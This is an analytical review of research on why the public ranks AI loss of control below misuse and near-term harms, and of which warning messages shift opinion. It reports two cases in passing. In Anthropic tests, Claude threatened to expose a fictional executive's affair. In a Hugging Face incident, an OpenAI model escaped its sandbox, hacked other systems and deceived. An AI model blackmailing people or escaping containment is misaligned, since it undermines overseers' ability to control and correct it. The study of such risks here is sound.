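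This explains the early campaigns well, but the film's American audience less well. Viewers under 38 were born after the war, and no city on the American mainland had been firebombed. The memories that made nuclear war seem real to them must have been mostly other people's, passed on through photographs, lessons and films. AI campaigners could also use films and lessons, although they have no past disaster like Hiroshima to show.

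The reply also undermines Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that people can't bear to think about mass death. If that were true, pictures of Hiroshima should have made nuclear war harder to face, but according to the reply, they helped to mobilise people. That response supports the idea that people need concrete examples.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to predict a later one. Their guesses were far too low. If a computer program copied itself and the number of programs doubled every day, there would be 1,024 after ten days, but someone who expected one new program a day would predict 11.

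Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people make the same mistake about AI. Systems that help build better systems could improve faster and faster, so anyone who expects steady progress will think that dangerous AI is further away than it is. They don't cite a test of whether people make this mistake about AI. A simple test would be to ask people to forecast AI's performance on a task several years ahead, then check whether those with the lowest forecasts worry least about loss of control.

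There is little evidence that people think loss of control is unlikely because they underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The AI researchers in the German comparison presumably understood the pace of progress better than the public did, but they thought loss of control was less likely. They might have made the same mistake, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that even highly educated people who know about the bias underestimate exponential growth. Most Americans already say that AI is advancing too quickly, though people can believe that without being able to predict where it will lead.

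### Why do people worry more about misuse?

When Americans had to choose in September 2026, more of them worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents. Yet experimental evidence suggests that people find an AI system more threatening, not less, when no human directs it. In the four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), giving people the idea that an AI was autonomous made it seem more harmful, but did not increase their support for policies to restrain AI.

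Likelihood is a better explanation. Germans thought criminal misuse far more likely than loss of control. Misuse needs only a capable system and a person with bad intentions, and everyone knows such people exist. Loss of control needs a system with the ability, the tendency and the access to undermine human control. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%. People can sense that more things have to go wrong without doing this calculation.

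### How much of the evidence comes from AI?

The table ranks the explanations by how well evidence about AI itself supports them. The order in the middle is debatable because that evidence is thin and indirect.

| Explanation | Evidence specific to AI |
|---|---|
| People think it unlikely | Supported by surveys in Germany and the United States that measured likelihood separately; also fits the greater worry about misuse |
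| Earlier technologies provide no precedent | Fits the most common fears in Anthropic's survey, but only in hindsight |
| Examples don't come to mind | Indirect: searches rose after news of chatbot-linked suicides |
| People have no personal experience of it | Mixed: educators worry more about dependency, but most workers don't fear for their own jobs |
| People are insensitive to the number of victims | Weak: impact ratings barely distinguish extinction from lesser harms, perhaps because of the scale |
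| It feels distant | None directly; personal stories had mixed effects on views about other policy problems |
| It sounds like science fiction | None; writers disagree about whether films raise or lower worry |
| People underestimate exponential growth | None in favour; AI researchers' lower estimates count weakly against it |
| People judge it by their feelings | Ratings in Germany point the other way |
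| People avoid thoughts of death | None in favour; the Harvard audience's reaction counts weakly against it, and the original effect replicates poorly |

Some of these explanations can be true together. For example, people may think loss of control is unlikely because it lacks precedents and memorable examples. The surveys show that people doubt it will happen, but not why.

### Is the public's order a mistake?

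People may have unbiased doubts about loss of control. Workers are already losing commissions to chatbots and fraudsters are cloning voices, while experts disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control. Hilliard and colleagues cite forecasts of extinction from AI that range from 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to 3% among AI experts. The specialists' 17% figure for misalignment was higher, but it referred to catastrophes far short of extinction. Someone who hears such different forecasts can reasonably worry more about harms that nobody disputes.

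Worry is also more useful when people can do something about the danger. A pensioner can agree on a password with her family in case someone clones her grandson's voice, but she can't do much about an AI agent in a data centre. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' study rated typical citizens' ability to reduce the risk of extinction at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for governments.

Experts also disagree about which AI risks matter most, so the public's ranking can't be faulted for departing from an expert consensus. Saeri and colleagues found that the top concerns of the specialists they surveyed varied widely, and suggest that this may partly reflect how readily specialists think of risks outside their own field.

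The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that even a small chance of extinction warrants attention. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". His principle is that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this principle when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal.

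Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers' warnings about the cold. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. Price says the acceptable risk for AI should be far lower because eight billion lives are at stake. He suggests a very rough upper limit based on the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. The aviation comparison is loose because a rate per flight doesn't translate easily into a limit for a whole technology.

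Price also answers two objections. One is that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI disasters. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The other is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. He accepts this as a fair point in general, but says the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

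The arithmetic supports him, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. That is reason to take the danger seriously, but how much to spend on it also depends on whether a policy would reduce the risk and what its drawbacks would be. Slowing AI down could delay medical advances, for instance, and almost half of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Price thinks society should deal with both near-term and long-term risks.

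The public's ranking is therefore defensible as a list of worries, but it would be a poor guide to how governments should divide their attention. Most people don't seem to want it used that way, since Americans in the AP-NORC poll rated keeping AI under human control about as important as protecting the workforce.

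## Which descriptions of loss of control have raised concern in experiments?

Warnings about AI catastrophe have raised people's estimates of the danger in most experiments, at least for a few minutes after reading. The effects are usually small in experiments with a control group, whose results are easier to trust. What a text describes seems to matter more than how human it makes AI sound. In one test, an appeal to expert opinion did worse than any other argument. Few researchers have tested loss of control by itself. Most of the texts also cover misuse or extinction in general, so their effects can't be attributed entirely to the idea of AI escaping human control.

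### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest test, a set of three framing experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different descriptions of an issue and compare their later answers. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

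Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of an article. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in topic.

People who read about existential threats thought AI was more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A difference of 0.25 would result if a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest did not move.

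In the third experiment, participants also answered on a ten-point scale. The difference on that scale was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale's length, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold about three of those would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

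Someone convinced by the headlines that AI might be able to destroy humanity may still not expect it to, or worry that it will. The headlines didn't reverse the earlier finding that people considered existential harms less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. People also thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and both more able and more likely to bring benefits than existential harm.

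In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Gilardi says respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. That goes a little beyond the data, because the main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact, and the answers mostly show that people find present harms easier to believe in.

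### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk from AI lowers concern about its near-term harms. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments partly to test this claim, which critics of the AI industry often make. They cite a 2023 *Scientific American* article in which Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged people to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Critics also say that speculation about future systems helps technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do.

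If the hypothesis is right, people who read headlines about existential threats should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the results. The adjusted P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted P |
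|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

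Six of the seven differences run against the hypothesis that headlines about extinction make immediate harms seem less important, although only one of those six is clearly more than chance. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. Missing the threshold is not enough reason to dismiss that result, but the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, and a simple average of the two results is about −0.16, or less than 2% of the scale's range. If the headlines do have this effect, it is probably tiny.

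The distraction hypothesis resembles an older idea from research on climate change, the finite pool of worry. On this view, people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one, just as a recession might make voters stop thinking about the climate. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't fit a simple version of this idea, because reading about one danger from AI seems, if anything, to make people slightly more inclined to believe in the others. Similarly, in the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one AI risk tended to worry about the rest.

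However, these experiments test the pool of worry only indirectly. A person can still believe that biased hiring software is common and harmful while thinking about it less. To detect that change, researchers would need to measure worry itself, or ask people to name the problems that matter most to them without giving them a list.

Critics can reply that an experiment on individual readers doesn't test much of their case, which is about the attention of newspapers, research funders and governments. These institutions have limited space, money and time, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. The experiment also couldn't remove the effects of earlier news coverage. By February 2024 the control group had lived through eight months of stories about the 2023 extinction statement, so if those stories had distracted people, everyone in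 the experiment would have started out distracted.

Another limit is that the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology but not otherwise representative. Participants also read only five headlines, and only once. The article reports how warnings about extinction affect views of immediate harms but not the reverse, so it leaves open whether reading many stories about deepfakes makes people take loss of control less seriously.

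### Human-like wording and alarming content

Writers often describe AI in human terms, saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "wants" something. Critics believe this misleads people about what AI can do. If they're right, it could also make loss of control easier to imagine, because a machine that wants things sounds more likely to resist its owners.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so those who remained had read the texts properly.

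Four groups read neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products). Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content, one describing the systems in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. For example, where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models think and make decisions, the plain version said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

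Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made almost no difference. The data on beliefs about loss of control were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one (a Bayes factor of about seven). The data favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes the researchers measured and were inconclusive for the other. They point out that a small effect could still build up over years of reading.

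This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which people found an AI more threatening when they thought of it as autonomous. A text can say in plain language that a system acts without human direction, and it can use the verb "think" about a program that suggests films.

A fifth group read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and a report by Anthropic on tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

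Among the 97 people in this group, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and average confidence that testing can make AI safe fell by 0.32 points. Both averages rose slightly in the neutral groups, so the falls can't have come just from answering the questions twice. The alarming material about catastrophe did not make readers more or less likely to think AI would replace human workers, a near-term harm, which is another small piece of evidence against the distraction hypothesis.

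The result for loss of control is harder to interpret. These are the average levels of agreement with statements about humans losing control, again on a five-point scale:

| What people read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
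| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| "Doomsday" packet | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Before reading, participants saw mild statements about losing control, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they saw stronger statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people agree with the stronger statements, whatever they have been reading, which is why every group seems to have become less afraid of losing control, even the people who had just read about catastrophe.

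Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, and the result was inconclusive. Comparing the groups' final answers is more informative, because participants were randomly assigned their reading and all responded to the same statements at the end. Doomsday readers finished about 0.6 points above people who had read about recommendation systems, a difference too large to be due to chance. The difference between Doomsday readers and people who had read neutral articles about language models was only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

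The neutral articles about language models therefore seem to have caused much of the increase in concern. According to one of them, nobody knows exactly how these systems function. Calmly telling people this may raise concern about loss of control nearly as much as telling them about disaster, but the researchers didn't set out to test that, and the two sets of neutral articles differed in many other ways.

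### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience mentioned earlier raised its median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%, which looks like a far bigger effect than any headline has produced. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin co-wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

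The median jumped partly because people chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to the next range, 60–80%, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer each time, 29 moved up and six moved down.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers.

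This is weak evidence about the public, because people who attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title are unusual. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about existential risk in 2023 gave a median probability of 5%.

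There was also no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after, for example, an hour-long talk by a sceptic. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to after listening to Soares, though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

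### Short arguments and the objections to them

Less committed audiences have been harder to persuade. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of around 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. In the main poll, with 500 people, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

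Even that may be mostly noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Participants were told it was an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Two of the genuine arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates. Participants also rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven, so asking people how convincing a message is may reveal little about whether it changes their minds.

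The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of hand, for instance because AI gives people tools that could cause a catastrophe or makes events move too fast. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents, which are closer to loss of control, ranked lower. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

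The pollsters first ran the survey with a list of counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them, and 12 didn't change them. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The sample was tiny, but the result points to a problem with nearly all of this research. People rarely hear a warning about AI without soon hearing someone dismiss it, so experiments that present only the warning will exaggerate its effect. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

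Results also depend on how researchers measure change. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. That is about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' research. Wilson's material may have been better, but Wilson also asked people to report their own change of mind. People can easily say they are more concerned out of politeness, which is harder to do when they give a number before and after.

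### Who gives the warning

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst of all in the AI Impacts polls. Participants read that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, with 5% as an example. One reader of the results suggested that the number was the problem, because 5% was lower than many participants' initial estimates and so would have reassured them. The median initial estimate was 11% and the average was 24%.

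If that explanation is right, the failure is evidence about the effect of the number more than the effect of experts. A simple test would give one group the statement with the number and another group the same statement without it.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus on beneficial uses of AI made people think scientists agreed. This led to more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. A similar message about loss of control would face the obstacle that experts disagree about it.

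The outlet that publishes a warning may matter too. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos. It had them rate their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10 before and after. Concern rose for every item:

| News item | Average rise in concern (0 to 10) | Rise in estimated chance of extinction from AI |
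|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 1.5 | About 8 points |
| CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 1.5 | 9 points |
| CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 1.3 | 9 points |
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky, on shutting AI down | 1.3 | 11 points |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy, on uncontrollable AI | 1.3 | About 4 points |
| Fox News article on Hinton | 0.9 | About 4 points |
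| Fox News video of the White House's response | 0.7 | About 8 points |

The organisation concluded that trusted outlets are more effective. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differed in content and format. One was a video about the White House's response to concerns, for example, while another was an article about how AI could go rogue. The two *Time* articles raised concern equally, yet one raised estimates of extinction risk almost three times as much as the other, so trust in the publisher can't explain all of the differences in effect. A proper test would show participants the same article under different outlets' names.

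An earlier study for the same organisation, Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, found an effect of similar size. Among 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, the average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw a news item. Videos had more effect than articles. The rises in both studies are several times larger than the one AI Impacts found, perhaps because a full article or a ten-minute interview is more persuasive than a short argument. But neither study had a control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning can guess how the researchers hope their answers will change.

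### Real incidents and personal stories

If people doubt loss of control because they know of no examples, a real example should reduce their doubt. Message testers found some evidence for this by chance. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

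In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious rewrote the script around this incident and dropped the three executives.

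According to the firm, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants treated the future risks as conjecture in July but took them seriously in August. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants also started mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, probably in part because the new script included an admission that the danger sounds like something from Hollywood. In these groups, at least, the resemblance to science fiction did not stop people from believing the story.

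This is promising but weak evidence. Engagious gives no figures for the effect, and different people may react differently for reasons unrelated to the script. The firm also made other changes between the rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. A cheap randomised experiment could settle the matter by having one group read about the Hugging Face incident, a second read the same events as a hypothetical, and a third read the executives' warnings.

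The closest randomised test of making a danger more concrete is the one described earlier, in which people wrote personal stories about satellite security or science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that this made the problem feel 0.80 to 0.90 standard deviations closer than writing about something unrelated did. The effect also appeared among people with a low opinion of AI. Support for action on satellite security rose by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.10, which could be chance, even though that problem also felt closer.

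### Fear, hope and a stated remedy

Warnings about AI often don't say what anyone could do about the risks. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that powerful future systems could lead to catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

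The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. After reading the frightening article, 9% of people rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

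The articles ranked differently on support for regulation. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though not by enough to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article seem to have supported regulation because they thought it would work and found the article believable, not because they felt hopeful. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more, and fear was the main driver of support for a six-month pause in AI development.

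So describing only the danger may be the best way to convince people that loss of control is a serious threat. A writer who wants support for rules can add a remedy without losing much of that support, and may gain some credibility. Johanna urges caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain why one did better.

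### How long does the effect last?

The experiments on AI warnings measured opinions immediately after people read, watched or listened to something. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but didn't survey the participants again to check. If half of the effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments lasted, it would be little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Repeated warnings might add up to more, or people might get used to them. The American polls described earlier show no sign of a lasting rise in concern after the 2023 extinction statement.

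| What people read or heard | Study | Design | Effect | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about existential threats | Hoes and Gilardi | Randomised with a control group, 10,800 people in three experiments | Perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm up 0.25–0.28 on a five-point scale; no consistent fall in ratings of immediate harms | Not measured |
| Human-like wording about AI | Hou and colleagues | Randomised against plain wording, 718 people | Little or none | Not measured |
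| "Doomsday" packet | Hou and colleagues | Before and after, 97 people, with neutral groups for comparison | View of AI's effect on society down 0.40 on a five-point scale; loss of control inconclusive | Not measured |
| Frightening, hopeful or mixed article | Johanna | Randomised with a control group, 1,200 people | Fear raised perceived risk most; all three raised support for regulation | Not measured |
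| Short arguments | AI Impacts | Before and after, with a dummy argument, 500 people | Estimated risk up about 1.3% | Not measured |
| News articles and videos, April 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after, no control group, 350 people | Concern up 0.7–1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 | Not measured |
| News articles and videos, earlier study | Georgiadis | Before and after, no control group, 500 people | Estimated chance of extinction up 6.8 points | Not measured; half may persist, judging by earlier research |
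| Talk and discussion at Harvard | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Before and after, no control group, 89 self-selected people | Average estimate of existential risk up 6 points | Not measured |
| Real incident in place of executives' warnings | Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups, not randomised | More persuasive, according to the firm; no figures | Not measured |

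## Which messages do people find most compelling?

When Americans compared short messages about AI, they preferred those about jobs and children and ranked those about existential risk last. Extinction also came last in a British trial, but jobs scored far below the environment there. The American test measured which messages people preferred but, unlike the randomised studies of changes in concern, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Campaigners disagree about whether to follow such rankings, because laws won by campaigning on jobs and children might do nothing about loss of control.

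### How MaxDiff works

The American test used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from small sets. Suppose a woman reads four messages, about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two picks show which message she finds more compelling in five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of children and weapons unknown.

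The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If ten people see the same four messages, the results might look like this:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

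MaxDiff stops people from calling every message excellent and is easier than ranking a long list. But the scores add up to zero, so one message's score can rise only if another's falls. The table would look the same whether all ten people would sign a petition after reading about extinction or none would sign after reading any of the four messages.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

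| Theme | Overall result | Where it did notably well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Second | The same older group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest appeal | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 35–44 |
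| Existential risk | Last | People aged 18–24, who ranked it fourth |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-to-last for most groups and fourth of six among the youngest adults. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article about campaign strategy, turns the abstract's finding into the claim that existential risk is last on the public's list of concerns in every demographic. A MaxDiff test of messages can't show that, because someone can be very concerned about extinction and still find a message about children more compelling.

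Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, even though they also raise the prospect of mass death. This fits poorly with the authors' argument that people turn away from reminders of mortality. They suspect that current security fears raised the score for weapons. That may be right, but it would also mean that people will engage with a deadly threat when it seems real.

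The first-place ranking for jobs may also overstate how well a campaign about jobs would work. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign would have to persuade them that the government could help.

### How much depends on the wording?

A single message can change a theme's score a lot. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average rises to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Having over a thousand respondents doesn't solve this problem, because each theme was still tested with only three messages. Three different messages about existential risk might have scored better,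 particularly if one had described an AI agent resisting shutdown.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme mattered more than its style. Within the jobs and children themes, plain statements of risk worked better than stories or claims that many other people agreed. They acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages. All four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy: the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They chose the themes and wrote the messages, and the results support the strategy they recommend, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

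In a British trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scores are not percentages of people willing to act.

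The two tests had similar results for extinction, so poor wording alone is less likely to explain the American result. Their results for jobs differ partly because they included different themes. The American test had no messages about the environment, and the British one had no separate theme for children and AI companions, so each left out a theme that might have scored higher than its top one.

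The British trial also came closer to measuring behaviour. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The post gives that figure only for the whole sample, so we can't tell from it whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction.

A message can also win a test because it exaggerates. For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research showed people a political advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and measured how far it moved them towards Democratic candidates. ITIF, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis and is far above the estimates in mainstream economic research. The objection applies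 to any campaign, because an advertisement that uses a false number to persuade more people will still score higher in a message test.

### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

A campaign doesn't have to choose a single theme. Engagious tried combining several in its dial tests of summer 2026, which it held separately with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm recommends a script in four steps:

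1. Current problems, such as job losses, harm to children, data centres and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by a real incident in which an AI system got out of its developers' control.
3. Future catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI acting alone.
4. Government remedies, such as safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

According to Engagious, this sequence worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. A rival script promising that AI would transform health, food production and the economy did badly because participants didn't believe many of its claims.

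But the firm expected before it began that a script should start with present concerns, and it doesn't report trying any other order. The groups might have responded just as well to a script that opened with the incident. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part or who the client was, so it's hard to judge how far the result applies to other Americans or whether the client had a stake in it.

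*UK Compass*, a larger British study, tested messages about policy. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights had YouGov survey 2,911 adults in December 2025, with extra respondents from ethnic minorities and closely contested constituencies. Weighting the sample to match the population reduced its effective size to 2,774. Respondents rated the persuasiveness of five messages moment by moment on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages about copyright, infrastructure and protections for workers scored between 71 and 76.

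The best messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. For example, a message about copyright might say that technology companies are training AI on songs without paying the musicians, and that the government should make the companies buy licences. Hopeful messages that named nobody and offered no plan appealed to people while they listened, but lost that appeal when people thought about them afterwards. This is also a reason to be cautious about Engagious's dial ratings, since a good reaction in the moment may not last.

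The British study was about how to win support for policies, so it doesn't show whether campaigners should talk about jobs or extinction. Its formula could work for either. For example, a message about loss of control could name a company, describe an AI agent that the company's engineers can't shut down, and call for a law requiring a tested off switch.

### The case for starting with everyday harms

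Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to build support by talking about jobs and children. They argue that most people already favour regulating AI but rank it low among political issues, so politicians can ignore them and listen to companies and lobbyists instead. If AI became a more prominent issue, doing nothing would be politically riskier, and campaigners could then press for independent audits, safety tests before release, and legal liability. Public anger about chatbots harming teenagers might produce such rules, which regulators could later use against larger dangers.

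*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After a teenage girl's death, her father's campaign drew attention to harmful content on Instagram, and the debate then turned to how platforms design their products. The resulting law covers much more than the original harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This is good evidence that a law can expand after it passes, but the Act has expanded mainly to cover more of the harms people encounter online, which is still far from regulating an AI agent running inside a company's own data centre.

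The post also contrasts a London march by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people marched in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition and the project did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a march. PauseAI UK also says it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, and that the two groups were present in equal numbers. The turnout is therefore a poor measure of what extinction warnings alone can achieve.

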